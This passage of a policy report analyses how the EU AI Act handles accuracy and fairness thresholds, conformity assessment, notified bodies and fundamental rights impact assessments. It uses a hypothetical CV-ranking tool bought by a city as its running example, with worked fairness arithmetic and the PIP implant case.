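The provider must still set the threshold, the score that counts as good enough. One option is to compare the tool with a human doing the same job, but the result depends on whether that human is a careful recruiter who reads every file or a tired one who skims them. The right comparison also depends on the tool's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app which replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may need a lower threshold. The provider must also decide whether every group has to meet the threshold or only the average, and how to treat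 uncertainty in the measurement. All these choices depend on what is measured and on whom, and without that information a threshold such as "at least 85 per cent" has no meaning.

### Equal error rates and unequal results

These decisions are most contentious when they concern fairness between groups. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives the example of a tool that screens CVs. A hundred people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. The tool recommends 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group.

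| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 5 | 8 |
| Total recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

Applicants from group B are only about half as likely to be recommended (a selection ratio of 24/45, or 0.53), even though the tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, which many people would call fair. Recommendations are also less reliable for group B, and a recruiter who noticed this might start to discount them, including the 16 that are right.

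The conflict follows from the different shares of qualified people, which statisticians call base rates. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *t* for the share of its qualified applicants that the tool recommends, and *f* for the share of its unqualified applicants that it recommends. Then:

- share of the group recommended = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*
- ratio of qualified to unqualified people among those recommended = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*t* ÷ *f*]

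Even if *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the results depend on *p*. The groups then have equal selection rates only if their base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, which means the tool can't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones. In the second formula, *t* ÷ *f* is 8 for both groups, but *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the ratio is eight to one in group A and two to one in group B. A tool that made no mistakes would be equally reliable for both groups, but it would recommend 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the selection ratio would fall to 0.40.

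The provider can choose to equalise something else. The table below keeps group A's results fixed and shows the effect on group B.

| What is equal between the groups | Recommended from B | Share of these who are qualified | B's qualified applicants found | B's unqualified applicants recommended | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 24 | 67% | 80% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Reliability of a recommendation | 18 | 89% | 80% | 2.5% | 0.40 |
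| Selection rates | 45 | 44% at best | 100% at best | 31% at least | 1.00 |

To make recommendations equally reliable, the provider would have to recommend fewer unqualified people from group B, which would widen the gap in selection rates. If it did this only by raising group B's cut-off score, the tool would also drop some qualified applicants, and the ratio would end up below 0.40. Equal selection rates would require a lower cut-off for group B, but EU equality law limits how far an employer may treat applicants differently by sex or ethnic origin to correct an imbalance.

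Accuracy alone would not show any of this. In the original example, the tool is right about 85 of the 100 people in group A and 88 of the 100 in group B. A provider could meet its duty to report accuracy by group by giving these two figures, which would suggest that group B fared slightly better.

The figure of 20 qualified applicants in group B may also be too low, if past recruiters overlooked good people in that group. Suppose ten of the 80 people recorded as unqualified were in fact qualified, and the tool recommended one of them, in line with its 10 per cent rate. The tool would then have recommended 17 of 30 qualified people in group B, or 57 per cent, against 80 per cent in group A. The equal error rates would be an artefact of the records, and further testing on the same records would not reveal it.

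Companies argue about this in practice. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers in France to women 93 per cent of the time, and those for mechanics to women 6 per cent of the time. France's equalities regulator ruled in October 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, answered that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. Napolitano reasonably reads that defence as a choice about fairness. Meta was in effect asking the regulator to judge the system by how well it predicted interest, while the regulator cared about who got to see the job.

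### What the draft on bias requires

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, but *Standardised bias?* notes that it leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The relevant draft, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that a provider can't optimise all the bias metrics at once. It requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, the provider must choose and justify a metric and set its tolerance for error before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

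Most of this is process. The provider must measure but can choose the metric. Fixing the tolerance in advance is a real constraint, because the provider can't look at the result and then decide that it is acceptable. But the provider can still choose a lenient test at the start. With the tool in the example, a provider that set a minimum selection ratio of 0.5 would pass, one that set 0.8 would fail, and one that chose equal error rates as its metric would pass with a perfect score. The provider has to justify its choice, so an authority could object, but the authority would have to dispute the reasoning because the standard gives no figure to cite.

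The starting list of groups is also limited. The Charter has no category for people with gaps in their CVs, so the provider itself would have to connect those gaps to disability or sex. The draft's scope, as listed by the German standards body DIN, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which suggests that what counts as bias will depend partly on how the companies themselves describe the system.

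The draft is stricter than much current practice in one respect. Napolitano reports that the provider has to show that the system is acceptable, whereas a looser test would presume it acceptable until someone proved otherwise. This matters for small groups because, with only eleven disabled applicants in the data, a conventional test would probably find no significant difference, and the provider could present that as a favorable result. Under the draft, the same result should count as a failure to show that the system is acceptable.

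The draft requires testing of the data and the system's outputs but only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so a provider could skip the outcome tests and still follow the standard. For the ranking tool, the outputs are the scores and the recommended list, and the outcomes are who gets an interview and who gets the job. The difference is understandable because the city has the outcome data and the provider may not. But applicants experience the outcomes, and a modest gap in scores can become a large gap in interviews if recruiters read only the top of the list.

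The draft also leaves open what should happen when a result is close to the limit. For job-matching platforms, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, propose that the system must rework its recommendations if a fairness metric crosses a preset threshold. Smaller deviations are logged and influence later decisions. This would catch a slow drift that a single pass mark would miss, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

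Suppose two providers follow the final standard, but one equalises error rates and the other equalises selection rates. Both can declare conformity in the same words, although their tools would give the city quite different lists. The declaration would not identify the tolerance, the fairness metric, or the groups that lost out under it. The bias profile should contain that information, but Napolitano points out that it is shared only between the provider and the authorities. Applicants have no right to know in advance which kind of fairness a provider chose. The city will get some accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but it would have to ask for the rest.

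### Whether standards should set numbers

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector can use a number and a test protocol to find that a tool fails, but if the requirement is only the word "appropriate", the inspector has to show that the provider's reasons are bad. Once a cited standard allows the provider to choose, the presumption of conformity also puts the burden of proof on the inspector. Fixed thresholds would also let the city compare bids, and they would take the decision away from the provider, which has the strongest interest in leniency.

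Recruitment already has a well-known numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted guidelines that treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example, at 0.53, would have fallen well short. Falling short triggered scrutiny, but an employer could still defend its selection method as related to the job. The rule is also practical because the ratio can be calculated without knowing who was really qualified.

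Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescriptive metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work" because the Act covers so many different uses. A 5 per cent error rate might be excellent in one use and unacceptable in another, and researchers in many fields disagree even among themselves about what error rate is acceptable. A fixed threshold can also do harm once providers design for it. If a standard required only a selection ratio of 0.8, a provider could meet it by recommending unqualified people from group B at random, which would help hardly anyone. Setting any fairness threshold would also settle the conflict between fairness metrics for every employer in Europe, although technical experts have no special authority on that question.

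*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the JRC, the Commission's science service, calls for standards that are clear, prescriptive and verifiable, but accepts that they may be unable to fix accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should instead ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate". That demands more than a written justification, but it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate it for a ranking tool without some outside agreement on what a good ranking is. One of the Commission's criteria for reviewing standards is that the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices, which will be awkward to apply to a standard that lets the provider choose its own tolerance.

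ISO 15197, the standard for glucose meters, shows what such agreement looks like. It settles all the decisions that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe. The metric is the distance from a laboratory value. The test data are blood samples from at least 100 people, with a prescribed spread from very low to very high glucose. The threshold is 95 per cent of readings within the limits. The standard also takes account of the harm errors do by requiring 99 per cent of readings to fall in the zones of a chart where a wrong reading would have little or no effect on the patient's health. Diabetes physicians drew up that chart by judging how dangerous different mistakes would be. This was as much a value judgement as any in recruitment, but the physicians made it together and published the result, so individual manufacturers did not have to make it in private.

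The argument against uniform thresholds is right about a single number for all high-risk AI, but it doesn't rule out separate numbers for each use. Glucose meters have a single purpose, a laboratory method that gives the right answer, and broad agreement on which errors are dangerous. A standard for ranking applicants for one kind of job could also have a single purpose, but there is no laboratory test for a good care worker, and people disagree about whether equal error rates or equal selection rates matter more. Until that changes, a performance limit for ranking applicants would rest on little evidence.

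A common measurement protocol would need much less agreement. A standard could require every provider of a ranking tool to report selection rates, precision and recall for the same groups, calculated in the same way, without setting acceptable values. Providers would still choose which of these measures to equalise, but buyers could see the choice. The committee's list of main projects includes no such standard. In the meantime, the city could require each bidder in its tender to report these figures on applications for the posts the city needs to fill, and could set a minimum if it can defend one.

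## Conformity assessments and what each certificate states

The draft standards leave the ranking tool's provider to choose its own fairness metric, accuracy threshold and limits on risk. For hiring tools, the provider itself must also check whether the tool complies with the Act before it goes on sale.

Article 43 determines who assesses each system. The *Article 43* page on the European Commission's help site for the Act gives the rules for the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus has since rewritten the rules for products in Section A of Annex I.

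| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including recruitment | Annex VI | The provider |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

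### How a provider assesses itself

SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), an online copy of the annex, lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that the design and development process and the plans for post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

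The ranking tool's provider can complete most of the first check by following EN 18286. For the second, someone at the company reads the file and decides whether, for example, a selection ratio of 0.53 is compatible with the Act. For the third, someone compares the file with what the developers did, such as whether they trained the tool on the data that the file describes. Annex VI does not require a new test or an assessor independent of the team that built the tool, though a careful provider would arrange both.

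The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for stating that the system meets the requirements, and affixes the CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the mark. The ranking tool's mark will have no number, so a personnel officer who knows the convention can see that no notified body assessed the tool.

According to a recital, the Act limits the role of professional certifiers outside product safety, at least at first, because their experience is in that field. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of Annex VII to hiring and the other uses in points 2 to 8. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

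Besides lacking a third party, internal control has a weakness that gets less attention. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality management system, whereas a notified body under Annex VII must keep auditing it. The provider must still monitor its tool after the sale, but no one checks again whether the provider follows its own procedures unless a market surveillance authority investigates.

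### A self-assessment in practice

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe a conscientious self-assessment in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Their system recognises emotions from faces for an art installation called RIOT, in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six areas, but they had time for only two, reliability and fairness.

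In an earlier attempt, they could only list the software's defects because nobody maintained it any more. This time they rebuilt the model so that they could fix the defects they found. The rebuilt version picked the right emotion out of four for about 54 per cent of the images. Further tests showed that its confidence in its predictions was only 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a random guess, which the accuracy figure did not reveal. The training images also had no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have checked the system for fairness.

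The researchers then enlarged the network, added images, labelled the faces by group with the help of software, and tested again.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for the lowest and highest of three ethnic groups | Not reported | 62% and 70% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 46% |

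They concluded that the improved version satisfied the catalogue in both areas. Its accuracy exceeded their minimum of 60 per cent, and they considered the gap of almost eight points between ethnic groups acceptable. They left the result for people over 70 as it was, because they could find no more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that other uses would require fixing this before certification.

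The people who built the system also set the minimum, judged the gaps and decided which group's needs could go unmet. Their decision may be sensible for an art installation, but the provider of a ranking tool could use much the same reasoning to justify failing applicants over 60.

An outside examiner might also have questioned why the researchers treat the rise in confidence from 27 to 79 per cent as a gain in reliability. If the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same images, neither version is well calibrated, because the improved one is about ten points too confident and the original was right twice as often as its confidence suggested. The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the two versions were evaluated on different mixes of images.

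Autischer and colleagues conclude that testing found faults that reviewing the documents alone had missed, and that the catalogue was most useful as a guide during development. The catalogue cannot replace the legal procedure because it is not a harmonised standard. Article 43 would currently require a commercial provider of this system to use a notified body rather than internal control, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics under Annex III and the Commission has not yet cited standards that cover the requirements for the system itself.

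### What a notified body examines

A provider using Annex VII can choose its notified body unless the biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. In that case, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The assessment has two parts, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out in full. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, and it examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. How far it can go beyond the documents depends on what it needs:

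- **Data:** it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant, but only as far as its task requires. The access can be remote.
- **Further evidence and tests:** it may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model:** it gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs this to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and submits a reasoned request. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

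The restriction on model access protects the provider's most valuable asset and, for many questions, does little harm. An examiner can measure how often a system misreads older people's faces by running it on their photographs, without seeing its parameters. Access matters more if the examiner needs to know why the system fails or suspects that it behaves differently under test.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and gives the conclusions and any conditions. For Annex III systems, the certificate is valid for at most four years. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system, with access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its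 systems, and may retest certified systems.

When a notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, it concludes that the system meets the requirements. As the certificate's name suggests, it may reach that conclusion mainly by reading the provider's documentation. If it finds the provider's tests satisfactory, Annex VII does not require it to run its own.

### What approval implied about PIP's breast implants

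A product on sale can differ from the one described in its approved file, and in 2010 this caused a scandal. French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer of breast implants, had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and examined the design of the implants. It made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected the business records or had the implants themselves examined.

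Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices directive then in force to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

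The Court also held that notified bodies act to protect the patients who receive the devices, but it left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland's approval therefore meant that PIP's quality system and its design on paper were suitable, not that anyone had opened an implant. Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies comparable discretion, and a court might well read it the same way, although *Schmitt* concerned a different law. The AI Act's audit rules are weaker than those that now apply to medical devices. After the scandal, the EU required unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices. Annex VII requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones, and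 tests during an audit are optional.

Software makes part of this problem easier. All copies of a version are identical, so they don't vary as batches of silicone can, and a notified body can test the product remotely. But a provider can replace a model within hours, so the body needs to establish that customers are using the version in the file.

PIP deceived its assessor, and a better audit might have caught the deception. The ranking tool's provider has no assessor. If it described one set of training data in its file and used another, only an employee, a customer or a market surveillance authority could discover the deception.

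### AI inside regulated products

For AI in Annex I products, the assessment procedure depends on the product. Jacobs and colleagues went through the product laws in Section A of the annex and worked out which procedures each category of product can use. Most of the laws draw on a set of modules from 2008, labelled A to H. The following modules are enough to show the problem:

| Module | What happens |
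|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer controls design and production itself |
| B with C | A notified body examines the product type, and the manufacturer then ensures that its production matches |
| G | A notified body checks an individual product |
| H | A notified body audits the full quality system |
| H1 | As H, with an examination of the design |

Annex VII largely corresponds to module H1, but H1 is rarely available under the product laws. The study names lifts and cableways as exceptions. Many other products can take a route without a quality-system audit, such as module B with module C, which is open to some toys and medium-risk protective equipment. The original AI Act added checks of the technical documentation to these routes, but did not add a quality-system audit. A notified body could therefore have approved the AI in a toy without examining how the manufacturer would detect and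 correct faults after the sale.

Jacobs and colleagues consider this a serious gap because a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or is opaque. The argument is convincing for systems that keep learning, but a good test can establish quite a lot about an opaque model that doesn't change. The manufacturer still has to notice when that model starts to fail in use.

Another criticism is that the older product laws classify products without regard to AI. The criteria include how invasive a medical device is and whether its materials might be toxic, and the size of a recreational boat. They don't cover the possibility that a system becomes more biased as it learns from its users' reactions. The machinery law was a partial exception, since it required third-party assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

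The Omnibus has dealt with the first criticism. The Commission had proposed adding an audit of the quality system but removing the checks of the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues, whose study appeared a week before the final text, warned that this would reverse the problem, because under module H a notified body could then audit the organisation without assessing the AI. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires both the audit and the documentation checks, as well as continued surveillance of the quality system.

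The second criticism still stands because the high-risk class depends on whether the product law requires a third-party assessment. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, the Omnibus confirms that they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI. They must then also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Annex VII requires a notified body to audit the quality system, but the Omnibus does not specify who performs the audit when a manufacturer takes this route.

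The assessments may also become narrower, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the AI Act's requirements can be replaced by equivalent ones in product law.

### Who is competent to assess AI

Member states designate notified bodies, and accreditation is the preferred way for a body to prove its competence. The accreditor assesses the body against a standard that matches the kind of work it does:

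| Standard | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing and certifying management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration in laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, services and processes |

European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII because the procedure "is based on more than just a QMS [quality management system] audit", as quoted by Jacobs and colleagues. The procedure also includes an assessment of the technical documentation, which is part of product certification. An auditor accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 can judge whether a company has a sound procedure for testing face recognition, but has not shown the competence to judge whether the face recognition is accurate enough.

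The recommendation is not binding. For module H, the association often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 with additional requirements on product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues find these choices largely suitable for AI. Their view is plausible, though they work in accreditation themselves.

Certifiers can meet a general standard without understanding machine learning. The Omnibus therefore introduced codes that define what each notified body may assess. Some codes refer to product laws, some to types of biometric system, and others to technologies such as image processing or generative AI. A body that wants to assess emotion recognition in video would need the code for emotion recognition and presumably the one for images and video. There is no code for recruitment. A company that offers the ranking tool's provider an "AI Act certificate" from a notified body is selling something outside the Act's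 procedure.

When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it listed delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the AI Act's application. The final regulation doesn't give the number of bodies that states have designated, but it makes designation easier. Where the product law allows it, a body can submit one application for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A body already designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

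Notified bodies that already assess products can also provisionally assess the AI in them, if the authorities have already checked that the bodies meet certain requirements of the AI Act, including independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules for AI in products apply only from August 2028, so this concession mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment. The number of bodies fully designated by that August will matter more.

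Biometric systems have no such concession, and their rules apply from December 2027. Demand for notified bodies will depend on whether the Commission cites all the relevant standards in time. If it does, providers that apply them fully can assess themselves. Otherwise, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body, and those bodies will have to work without agreed standards for accuracy or bias. The guidance for notified bodies, prEN 18285, is also still a draft. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, describes it as a framework that sets out the phases of an assessment and the evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements.

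### Four documents and what they cover

The ranking tool's provider might send the city a declaration of conformity, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a laboratory's test report. A company selling face recognition might add a notified body's certificate. Each of these four documents covers something different.

| Document | Author | Object | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | The provider | The AI system, judged against the Act | The provider's own checks, and a notified body's if one took part |
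| Technical documentation assessment certificate | A notified body | The AI system described in the documentation | The file, plus any data or tests the body considered necessary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | An organisation's management of AI, within a stated scope | An audit of procedures and records |
| Test report | A laboratory | One version of a system, under stated conditions | Measurements |

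The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is probably the easiest to misread. The standard, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should set up, maintain and improve its management of AI. Autischer and colleagues stress that certification under it does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because it concerns the management system and not an individual AI system. The certificate might not even cover the part of the company that builds the ranking tool, so the city should read the scope first. If the scope does include the tool's developers, the certificate is some evidence that they work in an orderly way and that an outsider has checked, but it contains no information about how the tool ranks care workers.

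The claim in a test report is much narrower. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 must state that their results relate only to the items they tested. If the laboratory ran version 3.1 of the ranking tool on 5,000 applications for warehouse jobs, the report gives results for that version on those applications. The report need not include a judgment on whether the results are good enough, and it gives the provider no presumption of conformity. Still, the city would learn more about the ranking from a report on the current version, using applications like the city's, than from the declaration and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate together.

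## The fundamental rights impact assessment

The declaration, the certificates and the test report describe the ranking tool or the company behind it, not the city's personnel office, its vacancies or the people who apply for them. The AI Act therefore requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers know more precisely how they will use a system and on whom, so they can identify risks that the provider did not foresee.

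The European Parliament added this duty during the negotiations. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) says that the Commission's proposal emphasised fundamental rights but failed to build them properly into its risk model. Companies had already long carried out human rights impact assessments of large projects, including a mine in Eritrea.

### Who must carry one out

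Article 27 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and it leaves out critical infrastructure. Within that range, four kinds of deployer must do a FRIA:

- bodies governed by public law, such as the city administration;
- private entities that provide public services, for example in education, healthcare, social services or housing;
- anyone who uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness or set a credit score, except to detect financial fraud;
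- anyone who uses AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

Because the FRIA requirement applies only to Annex III systems, a public hospital does not need a FRIA for an AI medical device that is high-risk only through Annex I.

The logistics firm generally needs no FRIA either, although it uses the same tool as the city. Some cases are borderline because the duty depends on what kind of organisation the deployer is, not on what it uses the system for. Read literally, the wording requires a private company that runs care homes to do a FRIA before it uses such a tool to rank applicants for its kitchen jobs. If the logistics firm drove children to school under a contract with the city, it might count as a provider of public services too.

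One argument for this line is that the Charter of Fundamental Rights is addressed mainly to public authorities, and people often can't go elsewhere when a public authority treats them badly. Banks and insurers are private, but a refusal of credit or health cover can do similar damage. The exemption also leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because the logistics firm must still obey equality law and the Act's other rules for deployers, and it will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment for a tool that profiles applicants.

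The case against distinguishing public from private employers is that a rejected applicant suffers the same harm from either. Equality law applies to both, and in *Egenberger* (C-414/16, 2018) the Court of Justice held that people can rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in disputes between private parties. Private employers may also need the assessment more. An interviewee in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, described public authorities as overly cautious and thought private businesses were more likely to push boundaries. The interviewee worked at an organisation that builds and uses AI for public benefits.

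Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have applied the duty to deployers of Annex III systems generally, again except in critical infrastructure. For recruitment, that seems the better rule. The public-service argument is a reason for a city to assess its housing allocation more carefully than a shop assesses its advertising, but not for two employers with the same tool to have different duties to applicants. A small firm that hires twice a year could reasonably fill in a shorter form.

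### The six required elements

| Article 27(1) | What the deployer must set out | In the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Ranking applications before a recruiter decides whom to invite |
| (b) | The period and frequency of use | For example, six recruitment rounds a year for two years |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including those with disabilities or foreign diplomas |
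| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | Qualified people placed too low to be read |
| (e) | How it will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Who can override the ranking, and with how much time |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Who re-reads a file, and who can stop the tool |

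Point (f) concerns measures for when a risk has materialised, and no point expressly requires the city to explain how it will prevent harm. FRA acknowledges that Article 27 doesn't explicitly address mitigation but treats mitigation as an essential part of the assessment. The list also doesn't require the city to consider whether it needs the tool, or whether another method would do the job with less risk. A city could fill in all six points truthfully, describe a serious risk of discrimination, and still comply with the letter of Article 27(1).

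Consultation is optional too. According to a recital, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. FRA calls consulting affected people and experts crucial. This seems right for the ranking tool, because a disability organisation would probably think of gaps in CVs sooner than the personnel office.

### Timing, reuse and notification

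The city must finish its assessment before first using the tool. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. This saves work if the city has already assessed the tool for one kind of office job and wants to use it for another. But it also allows the provider to send every customer the same generic assessment, which would defeat the purpose, since the provider doesn't know who applies to the city.

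The city has no fixed date for review. It must update the information when it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date, so an update depends on the city noticing.

Once the assessment is done, the city notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed template. The city may be exempt from notification if an authority has allowed the system onto the market without a conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security. It also enters a summary of the findings in the EU database.

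Nobody has to approve the FRIA, and Article 27 sets no waiting period after notification. The authority's silence does not amount to a favourable opinion. The article also does not forbid deployment after an unfavourable assessment. Parliament's 2023 text would have required a deployer to refrain from using the system if it could not find a detailed plan to mitigate the risks. Without that rule, the city has to decide for itself what result would stop it from deploying the system. Equality and data protection law still apply regardless of the FRIA's result.

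The duty applies from 2 December 2027, but if the provider markets the tool before then, the city may have until August 2030. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) expects providers of non-compliant systems to rush them to market before the rules apply. The city could then rank applicants for more than two years before anyone had to write down how the tool might affect them.

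### The 2026 amendment and the missing template

The Omnibus rewrote two paragraphs of Article 27, the one on data protection assessments and the one on the template. Readers need to check which version they have. Mishcon de Reya's page shows the old wording, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* prints the new paragraphs followed directly by the old ones, as if both were in force.

The old Article 27(4) required the FRIA to "complement" any data protection impact assessment that already met some of the obligations. The new text lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of that assessment or copy them into the FRIA. The new Article 27(5) requires the template to allow for this where relevant.

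The change is modest, because the city must still conduct a FRIA and can reuse only material that meets one of Article 27's obligations. For example, it can reuse a description of how the tool processes CVs from its data protection assessment. But if that assessment covers discrimination only in a sentence about "fairness", citing it will not meet point (d), which requires specific risks. A busy office may copy a document about data security and wrongly think it has completed the FRIA.

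The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, must write the template as a questionnaire, which may include an automated tool. It does not appear to have published the template yet. In December 2025, FRA reported that it was helping the AI Office develop it. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's page written after the Omnibus was adopted, still describes the official template as under development. The city can assess its tool without the template, but it cannot submit a completed copy until the template exists.

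Other models are available in the meantime, including a Dutch one for public algorithms, a Catalan one, and a methodology that a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2024. A form alone may not be enough. FRA cites a pilot of the Dutch model in which some government organisations lacked the expertise to carry out the assessment.

### How a FRIA differs from other assessments

The city's file may contain several documents with "risk" or "impact" in the title.

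| Assessment | Who does it | What it examines | What happens with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIA, Article 27 | Certain deployers | Risks to people's rights from one deployer's use | The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority |
| Risk management, Article 9 | The provider of any high-risk system | Risks to health, safety and rights from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | The provider must reduce the risks until it judges the remainder acceptable |
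| Data protection impact assessment | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data, if the risk is likely to be high | The need for the processing, its proportionality, and risks to people's rights and freedoms | If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority first |
| ISO/IEC 42005 assessment | Any organisation, voluntarily | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society | The organisation uses it as it sees fit |

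The provider's risk management concerns every customer the tool is meant for. It might show that the tool handles unusual CV layouts badly, but not that a third of the city's applicants use them because the local job centre hands out an old form.

The data protection assessment comes closest to a FRIA, and it is stricter in two respects. It must address necessity and proportionality, which Article 27 does not mention, and a bad result has a legal consequence. It can also cover more than data protection, since data protection law refers to people's rights and freedoms in general, but organisations have mostly used it to examine privacy and security. A FRIA at least requires the city to start from the people affected.

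ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on when to assess an AI system's impact, whom to involve and what to record. It contains recommendations, so a certifier cannot check compliance against it. It is also not a harmonised standard, and following it does not create a presumption that the city has satisfied Article 27. It may be most useful to the logistics firm, which has no template to wait for.

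### How organisations assessed risks before the duty applied

FRA wanted to know how organisations already assess high-risk AI. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The systems were in use or under development in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven interviews were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public, six of them jobseekers.

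None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Many assessments were informal. One provider of employment software held quarterly meetings to discuss the assumptions behind its test data, and considered these a risk management system, though it did not call them that. Another provider said that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

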